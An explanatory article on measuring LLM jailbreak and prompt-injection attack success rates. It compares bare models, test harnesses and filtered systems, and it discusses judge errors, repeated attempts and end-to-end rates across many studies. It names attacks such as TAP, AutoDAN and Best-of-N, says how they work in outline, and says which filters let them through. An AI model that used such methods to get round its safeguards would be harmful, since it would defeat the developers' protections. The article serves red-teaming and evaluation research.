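# Attack success rates on undefended test harnesses and on defended AI systems

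## What an attack success rate is measured on

Companies that release large language models train them to refuse certain requests, such as instructions for making weapons. Developers who build products on those models also have secrets to protect, including customers' files and the instructions they give the model. Researchers test these protections by deliberately attacking the models, a practice known as red teaming. They usually report the result as an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that a stated judge counts as successful on a stated target. Because the rate depends on that judge and target, it may differ from the chance that a real attacker would get through.

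How to interpret an attack success rate depends on what the researchers attacked. TAP is an automated jailbreak, a method for getting a model to write what its developer trained it to refuse. It uses a second language model to rewrite a harmful request until the target complies. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, ran TAP against Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download, and it succeeded on 98% of the harmful requests. They also passed the prompts and answers through LlamaGuard, a separate classifier that flags unsafe text, and only 8% of attempts went undetected. The success rate with the filter in place was therefore at most 8%, because that figure includes undetected attempts that got nothing harmful out of the model.

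### The formula

In its simplest form the rate is a fraction:

attack success rate = goals judged successful ÷ goals tried

A goal is something the attacker wants from the system, such as an answer to a particular forbidden question, and a researcher may make one attempt at it or several hundred. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that an attack success rate usually counts goals, not attacks. Some developers count single attempts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both figures. Outside biology and chemistry, single attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent automated search could still find a working attack in most scenarios.

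Five things determine an attack success rate: the target, the goals, the attack, the number of attempts per goal, and the judge, which is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Changing the judge alone can turn a very high rate into a very low one. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored one family of attacks at 96.0% with a keyword rule as judge and 2.7% with a language model.

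An attack success rate may include failures that would have happened without the attack. In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the tested systems gave unsafe responses to 11.08% of the prompts in their original form and 18.65% under jailbreak conditions. The second figure alone would overstate the effect of the jailbreaks, since the rate was already more than half as high without them.

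An attack success rate is measured on a model together with its settings and any software around it. VentureBeat reported in 2026 on Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. In a constrained coding environment, the attack failed on all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Neither test used extra safeguards.

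### Bare models, test harnesses and defended systems

A bare model is a language model that researchers query directly. It keeps its safety training, but nothing outside the model checks its inputs or outputs. Much of the jailbreak literature tests bare models, and so do some developers. For the jailbreak section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI attacked the main model without the classifiers and other safeguards it uses in production, and it describes the result as a measure of one layer of its defences.

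A "bare" model has still been trained. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also mentions a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards at all. Anthropic used it to test whether the model could run an influence campaign by itself. That test measured ability, and an attack success rate on such a version would be weak evidence about the model that customers get.

A test harness is a simplified program that researchers build around a model to attack it. Someone studying attacks on email assistants may not have one to test, so they write a script that gives the model an email and asks for a summary. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) took roughly this approach. It planted instructions in emails and tables and had two small open models summarise them. It left all defences out of the models' own instructions because its subject was detectors that would check inputs before they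 reached the model.

Harnesses are cheap to run, repeatable and open to inspection at every stage, but their results apply to a product only as far as the product resembles the harness. A harness that lacks the product's filters will tend to overstate how well attacks work. A harness can also overstate how well a defence works. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, tested a filter against attacks that disguise a harmful request. When the filter read the disguised text, which is all a deployed filter would receive, it blocked 28 to 30 prompts in 100. When the test code gave it the original request instead, it blocked 98 and attack success fell to 1%, a figure no deployed system could have produced. Zhang and colleagues audited four other published harnesses and found the same gap in how the code is structured, so researchers who build on existing harnesses could easily repeat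 the mistake.

A defended system is a model together with the filters, instructions and other controls of a real or realistic deployment. Tests on defended systems come closest to what most readers want to know, but they are harder to interpret because outsiders often cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the attack, and the company may change any component between tests.

### What a product puts around the model

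A request to a commercial product can pass through several stages. The first is the system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that the developer places before every user message. The system prompt alone can change the results. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through its programming interface with no system prompt.

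An input filter may then read the user's message and block it before it reaches the model. If the product uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), it looks up documents and gives them to the model with the question. A document planted by an attacker reaches the model only if the search selects it, and access rules may stop an attacker from reading someone else's document. The model then answers or refuses. Finally, an output filter may read the answer and withhold it. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a layered defence leaked nothing in 5,000 attacks with an output filter and leaked in 23 attacks without it.

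Other controls work across many requests. Rate limits cap the number of attempts in a given period, which matters for attacks that need hundreds of tries. Monitoring can pick up a pattern that no single message would reveal, and the company can then ban the account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats, with stricter refusals for accounts the company assesses as higher risk. An earlier overview from OpenAI (2025) also lists blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with fingerprints of known material. A researcher who runs a model and a filter on a private machine has none of these account-level controls, so even a test with both filters switched on may overstate what a persistent attacker would get from the live product.

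Safety training and outside filters can both lead to a refusal, so people can easily mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other. Safety training changes the model itself, so it is part of every copy of the model. A filter is a separate program that the deployer can tune or remove. Someone who downloads and runs an open model has no filter unless they install one.

Zhang and colleagues counted the filter's refusals separately from the model's. Their filter replaced the model's answer with a fixed sentence, which made every block identifiable. In the realistic setting, the filter produced 41 to 45% of the refusals and the model produced the rest. They also sent requests in a form that a text-only filter does not read. One system still refused 91 of 100 requests, and none of those refusals came from the filter. Pixtral-12B readily answers such requests, and attack success on it was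 59% and 61% with two text-only filters, against 60% with no filter. Testing only the system that refused 91 requests would have made the filter look effective, which is a good reason to measure the model without a filter too.

### Four meanings of "extraction"

Researchers use the word "extraction" for attacks with quite different aims:

- The attacker may want the system prompt. A tester who wrote the prompt can check success by comparing the output with the original.

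- The attacker may want documents from a connected store, such as the files behind a RAG system. Here too the tester can compare the output with a known text, provided they control the store.

- The attacker may want training data, meaning passages that the model memorised during training and can reproduce. To confirm a hit, the tester needs the training data itself or a large body of text that probably overlaps with it.

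- The attacker may want forbidden content, obtained by a jailbreak. There is usually no original to compare with, so the judge has to decide whether the answer is harmful and whether it responds to the request at all.

A defence that works well against one of these may do nothing against another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with a calculation based on detection rates it declares as assumptions. A direct injection succeeds 40% of the time against the model alone and 6% of the time once an input and an output filter are in place. Requests for documents the user has no right to see pass the model and both filters every time, and only access control on the documents themselves stops them. Although these figures are not measurements, the reasoning seems sound, because a polite request for a payroll table contains no harmful wording for a classifier to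 detect.

### Static attacks, adaptive attacks and false alarms

An attacker fixes a static attack in advance, without regard to the defence it will meet, but designs or adjusts an adaptive attack for a particular defence. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with both. The static test used a fixed set of prompts, which attacker models had written to get past GPT models. In the adaptive test, the attackers read the model's answers and changed their approach over several turns.

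Static prompt sets have a known bias when developers use them to compare generations of models. OpenAI notes that its older models were bound to do badly on prompts designed to beat them. A newer model may do well because its training included similar prompts. To check for this training effect, OpenAI took half of each set from an attacker that it had not used to generate training data.

An attack can be adaptive towards one part of a system and static towards another. TAP adjusts its prompts to the model's answers, but the published method does not account for LlamaGuard. The 8% in the opening example is therefore the success rate of an attacker who has not tried to get past the filter, and it can't be used to estimate the rate for an attacker who has. OpenAI's multi-turn attackers were similarly limited because they adapted to a model without its production classifiers.

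Any filter can bring attack success to zero by blocking everything, so a low rate on a defended system means little without the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the defence blocks. The false positive rate also depends on the test material. Biswas set three detectors to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in a standard dataset, then tested them on other material at the same thresholds. One detector, ProtectAI-v2, flagged 40% of harmless documents and 46% of harmless prompts that contained words typical of an attack, yet it still missed about two thirds of the instructions hidden in documents.

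### Why two separate rates are not enough

End-to-end success means that an attack passes every stage of the system and achieves its goal. Xin and colleagues write a filtered system as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the prompt. The inner filter checks the prompt, and the outer filter checks the model's answer. The attack succeeds only if neither filter blocks it and the judge finds that the final output meets the harmful goal.

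*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which concerns AI systems that act in a physical environment, distinguishes two rates. The bypass rate is the share of unsafe episodes in which the guardrail never intervenes. The hazard success rate is the share in which the harm actually happens. It is typically lower because the agent may fail to carry out an instruction that got past the guardrail.

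Often a reader has only a success rate on the bare model and a detection rate for the filter, and it is natural to multiply them. Suppose a researcher tries 100 attack prompts on a bare model and 80 succeed. A filter, tested on the same prompts, blocks 90 and lets 10 through. If blocking is unrelated to success, then 80% of those 10 will work, which gives 8 end-to-end successes:

| | Filter lets through | Filter blocks | Total |
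|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Succeeds on the bare model | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Fails on the bare model | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two tests give only the table's totals, and the four numbers inside it come from the assumption. The 10 prompts that pass the filter could all be among the 80 that work on the bare model, which would give 10 end-to-end successes, or all be among the 20 that fail, which would give none. In general, if a share *s* of the attacks succeeds on the bare model and a share *p* passes the filter, the end-to-end rate is between max(0, *s* + *p* − 1) and min(*s*, *p*).

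Both extremes are plausible. The strangeness that gets a prompt past the model's training may also be what the filter detects, so the prompts that get past the filter are mostly ones the model would refuse. Or the filter may catch clumsy attacks and miss fluent ones, which may also work better on the model. With an output filter, the count of undetected attempts also includes attacks that had already failed, because a refusal is harmless text and a good filter lets it pass. This matters for one case in Xin and colleagues' results. AutoDAN, another automated jailbreak, succeeded on 17% of goals against the bare Llama-2 model, while 57% of its attempts went undetected by OpenAI's moderation filter.

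Separate rates can limit the end-to-end rate to a narrow or a wide range. For TAP on Mistral-7B, a 98% success rate and an 8% undetected rate put the end-to-end rate between 6% and 8%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calculates a rate of 6% by multiplying 40%, 30% and 50%, which assumes that the layers are independent. Without that assumption, the rate could be anywhere from 0 to 30%.

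Biswas recorded whether each of 210 hidden instructions got past a detector and whether it worked on the model. With Qwen2.5-7B as the model, 41% of the instructions worked, and the larger of the two Prompt-Guard-2 detectors missed 56%. These two figures are consistent with any end-to-end success rate up to 41%. The measured rate was 25%, close to the 23% expected if the two outcomes were independent. The other detectors also missed working and failing attacks at similar rates. Independence was therefore a decent approximation here, although a sample of 210 is too small to rule out a moderate dependence and another filter may behave differently. Measuring end-to-end success requires scoring the same attacks at every stage. Researchers can calculate it afterwards if they kept the result for each prompt, but the two published percentages alone are not enough.

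## When two attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates contain basic mismatches, which they illustrate with a drug trial. In their example, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. Concluding that the new treatment is better assumes that other patients would respond in the same way and that three-year survival is a sensible measure of "better". If the trial had counted two-year survival for one group and three-year survival for the other, no careful reader would accept the conclusion.

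### Two conditions for a fair comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a published rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, researchers need a threat model with three parts:

- a success criterion, which settles what counts as undesirable behaviour
- a distribution of goals, meaning the range of things attackers might ask for and how often each comes up
- conditions, such as what the attacker knows about the target and how much effort the attacker can spend

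They also need a rule for turning several attempts at a goal into one verdict. A real test only approximates all this, using a judge in place of the success criterion and a finite list of prompts in place of the distribution of goals.

Two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. If they aren't, even a perfect judge and unlimited data would not help. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately estimates its own probability. A confidence interval can't establish either condition because it covers only chance variation in the sample.

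A poor list of prompts can undermine validity on its own. In a large survey of jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for prompts about political activities, which OpenAI's policy restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts against the policy and found one whose answer would clearly have violated it, seven that were borderline, and two that were clearly allowed. Many of the prompts asked only whether the model could do something. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

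### 392 answers against one

Their main worked example is a comparison by Huang and colleagues on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Huang and colleagues had developed Generation Exploitation, a jailbreak that varies the settings controlling how randomly the model picks its words. They reported a success rate of 0.89 for it and 0.31 for GCG, an older method that searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt.

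GCG ran 500 steps of search on each harmful prompt and generated one answer with the final string, which was then judged. Generation Exploitation generated 8 answers at each of 49 settings, or 392 answers per prompt. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and only that one was judged. Generation Exploitation's 0.89 therefore roughly estimates how often at least one answer in 392 succeeds, while GCG's 0.31 estimates how often a single answer does. If a prompt has a 1% chance of success on each answer, it has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392. Both rates could be accurate without showing which attack was stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 tries as well, using the strings it produces during its search.

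They also reran the experiment to test the effect of the settings, with 49 answers to each of 100 prompts at every setting. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the success rate for a single answer stayed near 0.2 except at the most random settings, while the success rate for the best of 49 answers rose steadily with randomness. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many prompts, but it raised the chance for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, which made at least one success in 49 tries much more likely for those prompts.

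Repeating a harmful prompt unaltered can be a strong attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, each with about 50 tries per goal, with a baseline that sent each harmful prompt once, unaltered. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the baseline's success rate was 0.31 and the best jailbreak's was 0.88. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unaltered prompts 50 tries at a high randomness setting, the success rate was 0.83. They used a different judge, so the 0.83 and the 0.88 are not strictly comparable either. Still, most of the other jailbreaks scored below 0.6 on this model, and it is doubtful that they added anything to plain repetition.

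### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At 5% a try, 50 tries give about 92%. At 1% a try, they give about 39%. Consider a defence that cuts the chance per try from 5% to 1%:

| Tries per goal | Success without the defence | Success with the defence | Apparent reduction |
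|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 80% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 76% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 57% |
| 392 | over 99.9% | 98% | 2% |

The defence is equally good in every row. If a researcher allowed one try against the bare model and 50 against the defended system, the attack success rate would rise from 5% to 39%, and the defence would seem to have helped the attacker.

In practice, the assumption of independent tries with a single fixed *p* is doubtful, mainly because some goals are much easier to achieve than others. Suppose half the goals succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 5% a try, but after 50 tries only about half the goals have succeeded, not the 92% the formula gives. Putting the average *p* into the formula always gives a figure at least as high as the true one, because extra tries add little on easy goals and nothing on impossible ones.

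*Escaping Alignment* (2026) gives direct evidence of this spread, from 12 million answers by a small Qwen model to 400 harmful prompts in 100 variations each. The prompts differed both in how hard they were and in how much rewording helped. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes SABER, a method by Feng and colleagues that replaces the single *p* with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over probabilities from 0 to 1. SABER uses 100 samples to predict success over 1,000 tries.

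Attempts can also affect one another. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts. On a defended system the attacker may do much worse, because a filter that blocks a message once will usually block the same message the next 49 times, and the company may close the account.

### How the judge changes the rate

In 2024 the best-known complaint about jailbreak research was that its judges counted too many attempts as successes. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) wrote that it was "perhaps more common than not" for developers of jailbreaks to exaggerate their effectiveness substantially. For example, Yong and colleagues had claimed that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, most of the answers were empty or incoherent.

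Many judges of the time counted any answer without an explicit refusal as a success. The StrongREJECT judge also scores whether the answer would be of use:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A cooperative answer with nothing specific or convincing in it scores 0, the same as a refusal. Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human labels on 1,361 responses. On a 0-to-1 scale, a judge that only searched for refusal phrases scored responses 0.484 too high on average, while the StrongREJECT judge was 0.012 too high. The phrase search's ranking of the 17 jailbreaks correlated negatively with the human ranking, with a rank correlation of −0.394. One reason, Souly and colleagues found, is that jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make the model less capable, so the answers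 that didn't refuse were often useless.

A better judge still makes errors, and Chouldechova and colleagues show what errors do to a comparison. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With one attempt per goal, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems each have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The measured rate is 46% if the judge recognises 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, and 60% if it recognises 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes. Using the same judge with equal accuracy on both systems is therefore not enough to make their measured rates comparable.

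Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two models by attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues cite tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six current judges against human labels. Five are procedures for prompting a general language model, and Mu ran all five on the same model so that any differences would come from the procedures. The sixth, HarmBench, has its own trained classifier. One of the five, JADES, breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answers separately. On 400 responses from four older models, JADES agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, StrongREJECT 89.5% and HarmBench 88.3%.

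Mu also used a harder set of 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, with no outright refusals, of which people had labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. Mu's percentages for three of the judges imply these counts:

| Judge | Agreement with people | Successes recognised, of 73 | Failures wrongly flagged, of 257 | Resulting success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| JADES | 95.2% | 67 | 10 | 23.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 93.0% | 65 | 15 | 24.2% |
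| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 55 | 30 | 25.8% |
| Human labels | | 73 | 0 | 22.1% |

The overall rates are close, even though JailbreakBench, which asks a model for a single verdict, got 48 of the 330 responses wrong. Its missed successes largely cancelled out its false alarms, but this depends on the mix of responses. If none of the attacks had worked, the same false-alarm rate would have produced a success rate of about 12%. JADES's lead on the set of 400 responses needs some caution because its developers assembled that set, though it also came first on the other one.

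Other tests have found much larger disagreements. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 labelled responses. A dedicated classifier recognised 97% of the successful attacks, while three general chat models recognised between 6% and 65%. A judge's measured success rate equals the true rate times the judge's recall divided by its precision. The classifier's measured rate was therefore about 17% above the human-labelled rate, and the weakest chat model's was less than a tenth of the human-labelled rate. In *Escaping Alignment*, one judge counted 4.4% of the 12 million answers as successes, and a stricter judge counted 0.3% of the same answers.

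*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the most pessimistic, finding in an audit with 6,642 human-verified labels that judges often performed little better than chance. This may not conflict with Mu's figures, because the audit included only responses that one automated judge had already flagged as harmful, leaving out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But an attack success rate counts only flagged responses, so errors among them matter more than the easy cases.

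The audit also found that repeated attempts make false alarms worse. Best-of-N, an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt, may generate up to 10,000 answers per goal, and one wrongly flagged answer counts as a success. By the formula above, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would produce a 39% success rate over 50 independent tries, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

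Rankings seem to be more stable than rates, despite the reversal with the Claude models. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compared a keyword judge with a language-model judge on 79 models. The two judges gave different success rates but similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.87. However, a reader needs the rates to know whether a filter cuts successes by half or by nine tenths.

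### What must stay fixed when the target changes

Applied to a bare model and a defended system, the two conditions require everything except the defence to match:

- The model must be the same version, with the same system prompt, randomness settings and limit on answer length. If the claim is about a whole product, the system prompt may differ, but then the gap is no longer due to the filter alone.

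- The goals must be the same, because a filter may be good at detecting requests about weapons and poor at detecting fraud.

- The attacker must have the same number of tries and the same rule for counting a goal as achieved. With a static attack, the prompts should be identical. With an adaptive attack the prompts will differ, and the procedure and budget have to match.

- The success criterion must be the same, and the judge's error rates should be similar on both targets.

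- Researchers must decide how to count blocked requests and technical errors. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction* counted both as refusals. That is reasonable for blocks if the target is the whole service, but it makes an outage look like a safety feature.

Similar judge error rates are probably the hardest of these conditions to meet. Suppose 100 attack prompts get 20 harmful answers, 40 plain refusals and 40 useless, rambling answers from a bare model. The judge correctly flags all 20 harmful answers but also flags 10 of the rambling ones, so the measured rate is 30%. A filter is then added that blocks the 40 prompts that led to rambling and returns a fixed refusal, which the judge does not flag. The measured rate falls to 20%, although the attacker still gets the same 20 harmful answers.

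When the judge's error rates are the same on both targets, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. An imperfect judge that is better than chance therefore shrinks the gap but doesn't reverse it. If the measured gap is in the opposite direction from the one expected, the cause must be a real effect, unequal judge errors, or random variation.

### A paired test: the MLCommons benchmark

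The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published by a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, keeps most of these things fixed while changing the attack. The researchers sent 264 harmful prompts, 24 in each of 11 categories, to eight models. They then disguised the prompts with known jailbreaks and sent them to the same models with the same settings. The same automated judge scored both sets of answers, and the results cover eleven jailbreaks. Both rates count single answers, so the comparison avoids the mismatch in the Generation Exploitation case. An attacker who could try all eleven jailbreaks on a goal would succeed more often than the published average.

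The rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The increase was largest where the initial rate was lowest. For violent crimes, the rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, while for sexual content it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. The gap was 19.8 points in an earlier version of the benchmark, but MLCommons warns against reading the difference as progress because the models, prompts, attacks and judge all changed.

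The average also hides a split between the models. The three smaller ones had a mean gap of about 21 points, which leaves the five larger ones with an average near zero. Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning that they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to the plain prompts. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* offers several possible causes:

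- The model may have failed to understand the disguised request and answered harmlessly for that reason.

- The judge may have failed to decode a disguised answer and passed it as safe.

- The model may have recognised the form of a known jailbreak and refused. That would be real resistance, though such a model might also refuse harmless requests written in the same form.

The published results cannot distinguish among these, and the randomness of the models' answers may also have played a part.

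The judge's errors make the question harder to settle. On a calibration set of 859 human-labelled responses, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If those error rates applied to the whole benchmark, the measured attack success rate would be at least 37.9% even if every response were safe. It was 18.65%, so the calibration responses must have been harder to judge than the benchmark's own. The published error rates therefore can't be used to correct the published results. The judge's error rates may also have differed between plain and disguised prompts, which alone could produce a negative gap.

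The paper mentions no input or output filter around any of the eight targets, so they appear to have been bare models. All eight are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the researchers chose them from the catalogue of Together AI, a hosting company. The method would also work on systems with guardrails, which MLCommons expects to be more resilient, but the researchers didn't test any for this release, and MLCommons has deferred closed commercial systems to later versions. The gap of 7.57 points therefore measures the effect of adding jailbreaks to requests sent to bare models, and it can't be used to estimate how much a filter would help.

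## Jailbreak attacks tested again behind content filters

To find out how much a filter helps, researchers have to score the same attack prompts with and without it. Xin and colleagues did this for hundreds of combinations of attack, model and filter in a study that appeared in December 2025 and later in the Findings of the computational linguistics conference ACL 2026. They concluded that earlier work may have overestimated how well jailbreaks succeed in practice, because it attacked models without the filters that products place around them. Their figures for several well-known attacks support this, but less strongly than they first appear to, because the rate they report behind the filters isn't a success rate.

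### Ten attacks, seven models, six filters

Xin and colleagues merged five existing collections of harmful prompts and removed those that overlapped in meaning, which left 417 prompts in ten categories. They paired each one with a harmless prompt on the same topic. For example, they paired a request for bomb-making instructions with a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved.

Xin and colleagues tested ten published jailbreaks on five small open models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and two commercial ones (GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o). They ran nine of the jailbreaks on the open models and eight on the commercial ones. GPT-4 judged each answer on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers accessed the commercial models through OpenAI's API, so the "bare" rates for those two already reflect any filtering that OpenAI applied there.

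They tested six safety filters:

- OpenAI's moderation service, which sorts text into categories such as violence, hate speech and self-harm
- LlamaGuard, the classifier from the opening example
- PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta that looks for jailbreaks and prompt injections
- InjecGuard, a classifier of the same type whose developers trained it to raise fewer false alarms
- GradSafe, which examines how a prompt acts on the internals of a Llama-2 model
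- o3, a general reasoning model from OpenAI, which Xin and colleagues simply asked whether a text described harmful behaviour

GradSafe can only check prompts. The other five check the prompt and then the model's answer.

### Detection rate and pass rate

The detection rate is the share of harmful samples that a filter flags. Each filter has one detection rate for prompts and, except for GradSafe, another for answers. The pass rate is the share of samples that the filter flags at neither stage. All these rates are calculated over the full set of harmful goals, whether or not the attack worked. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, uses a similar "pass guardrail rate".

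LlamaGuard flagged 87% of TAP's prompts to Mistral-7B and 69% of the answers. If its misses at the two stages were unrelated, about 4% of samples (13% × 31%) would pass both, but the measured rate was 8%. For AutoDAN on the same model, this calculation gives 6%, and the measured rate was 13%. The prompts that LlamaGuard misses evidently tend to produce answers that it also misses, so running one classifier twice gives less protection than two independent checks would.

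The detection rates also limit the pass rate, which can't be higher than 100% minus the larger detection rate or lower than 100% minus the sum of the two. Some published figures break these limits. LlamaGuard flagged 92% of the prompts that the ReNeLLM attack sent to GPT-4 Turbo, so at most 8% could pass, but the published pass rate is 21%. PromptGuard flagged 99% of the prompts that another attack, PAIR, sent to GPT-4o, but the published pass rate is 29%. More than half of GPT-4o's figures for an attack called Adaptive are also identical to its figures for ReNeLLM. These are probably copying errors. They are too few to change the overall pattern, but they make it risky to quote any single figure without checking it.

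The figures below are all within the limits. The last column uses the formula for combining two separate rates to show what end-to-end success could have been:

| Attack and model | Filter | Bare success | Prompts flagged | Answers flagged | Pass rate | Possible end-to-end success |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TAP, Mistral-7B | LlamaGuard | 98% | 87% | 69% | 8% | 6–8% |
| TAP, Mistral-7B | OpenAI moderation | 98% | 71% | 34% | 28% | 26–28% |
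| Adaptive, GPT-4 Turbo | LlamaGuard | 97% | 100% | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| CodeChameleon, GPT-4o | OpenAI moderation | 71% | 10% | 59% | 41% | 12–41% |
| ReNeLLM, Vicuna-7B | GradSafe | 85% | 1% | n/a | 99% | 84–85% |
| CodeChameleon, Vicuna-7B | OpenAI moderation | 12% | 2% | 19% | 81% | 0–12% |
| DeepInception, Qwen2.5-7B | GradSafe | 0% | 15% | n/a | 85% | 0% |

Adaptive's success rate fell the most. It succeeded on 97% of goals against GPT-4 Turbo without a filter, but LlamaGuard flagged every one of its prompts. Despite its name, Adaptive adapts to the model, not to any filter. ReNeLLM's success rate barely fell with GradSafe in place, and at least 84% of its attempts on Vicuna-7B must have succeeded end to end. With LlamaGuard instead, its pass rate on Vicuna-7B was 5%.

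### Why a pass rate can exceed the success rate

CodeChameleon succeeded on only 12% of goals on Vicuna-7B with no filter, but its pass rate with OpenAI's moderation service in place was 81%. The pass rate is higher because it also counts failed attacks, as long as the filter misses the disguised prompt and finds nothing to flag in the harmless answer. In the most extreme case, none of DeepInception's attempts on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded, but 85% of them passed GradSafe.

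The pass rate includes answers that may be of little use to an attacker. In one published example, PAIR sent GPT-4o a prompt about a banned ingredient, and GPT-4o answered with a cocktail recipe using elderflower liqueur and lime juice. OpenAI's moderation service flagged neither the prompt nor the answer. Another example that passed was closer to what the attacker wanted, an article alleging a cover-up that linked 5G networks to the COVID-19 pandemic.

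The published pass rate doesn't meet Xin and colleagues' own definition of a successful jailbreak because it leaves out the judge. They do separate successful from failed attacks for Mistral-7B, but the distinction matters least there. TAP, PAIR, AutoDAN and Adaptive each succeeded on at least 94% of goals against the bare model, so its pass rate and end-to-end rate are nearly the same. For models that resisted more attacks, the pass rate is only an upper limit on the end-to-end rate.

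This also weakens one of their explanations. They observe that Llama-2 and Llama-3.1 resist most attacks, and suggest that pass rates are higher on these models because the attacks that do succeed produce stealthier prompts and answers. AutoDAN's results suggest a simpler explanation. With OpenAI's moderation service, its pass rate was 45% on Llama-3.1 and 37% on Mistral-7B. The service flagged slightly more of the prompts on Llama-3.1 (54% against 49%), so the prompts were no stealthier. It flagged far fewer of the answers (2% against 47%), but most of Llama-3.1's answers contained nothing to flag, because AutoDAN succeeded on only 6% of goals against that model, compared with 98% against Mistral-7B.

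### The cost in blocked harmless requests

Xin and colleagues also ran the six filters on their 417 harmful prompts and 417 harmless counterparts with no jailbreak applied. The results are below, next to each filter's pass rate for TAP on Qwen2.5-7B, where TAP succeeded on 98% of goals without a filter:

| Filter | Plain harmful prompts flagged | False positive rate | Pass rate for TAP on Qwen2.5-7B |
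|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% | 28% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% | 9% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 54% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 13% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 1% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0% |

PromptGuard flagged essentially every prompt, including harmless ones, so its near-zero pass rates are not evidence that it can recognise an attack. Xin and colleagues report its false positive rate and criticise it for over-flagging, but they still name PromptGuard and o3 as their leading examples of effective filters. They also cite these two filters to explain why even ReNeLLM, one of the less conspicuous attacks, eventually fails. If PromptGuard is excluded, only o3 supports both claims.

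The way Xin and colleagues used PromptGuard may partly explain why it flagged harmless prompts. PromptGuard gives each text a probability of being benign, a jailbreak or an injection, and they added the last two to get a harm score. They describe this score as especially useful for third-party content, such as a web page the model reads, where an instruction is suspicious. A user's request is nearly always an instruction, so a classifier for hidden instructions could easily flag it. They set a very high threshold of 0.99, but PromptGuard still flagged harmless prompts.

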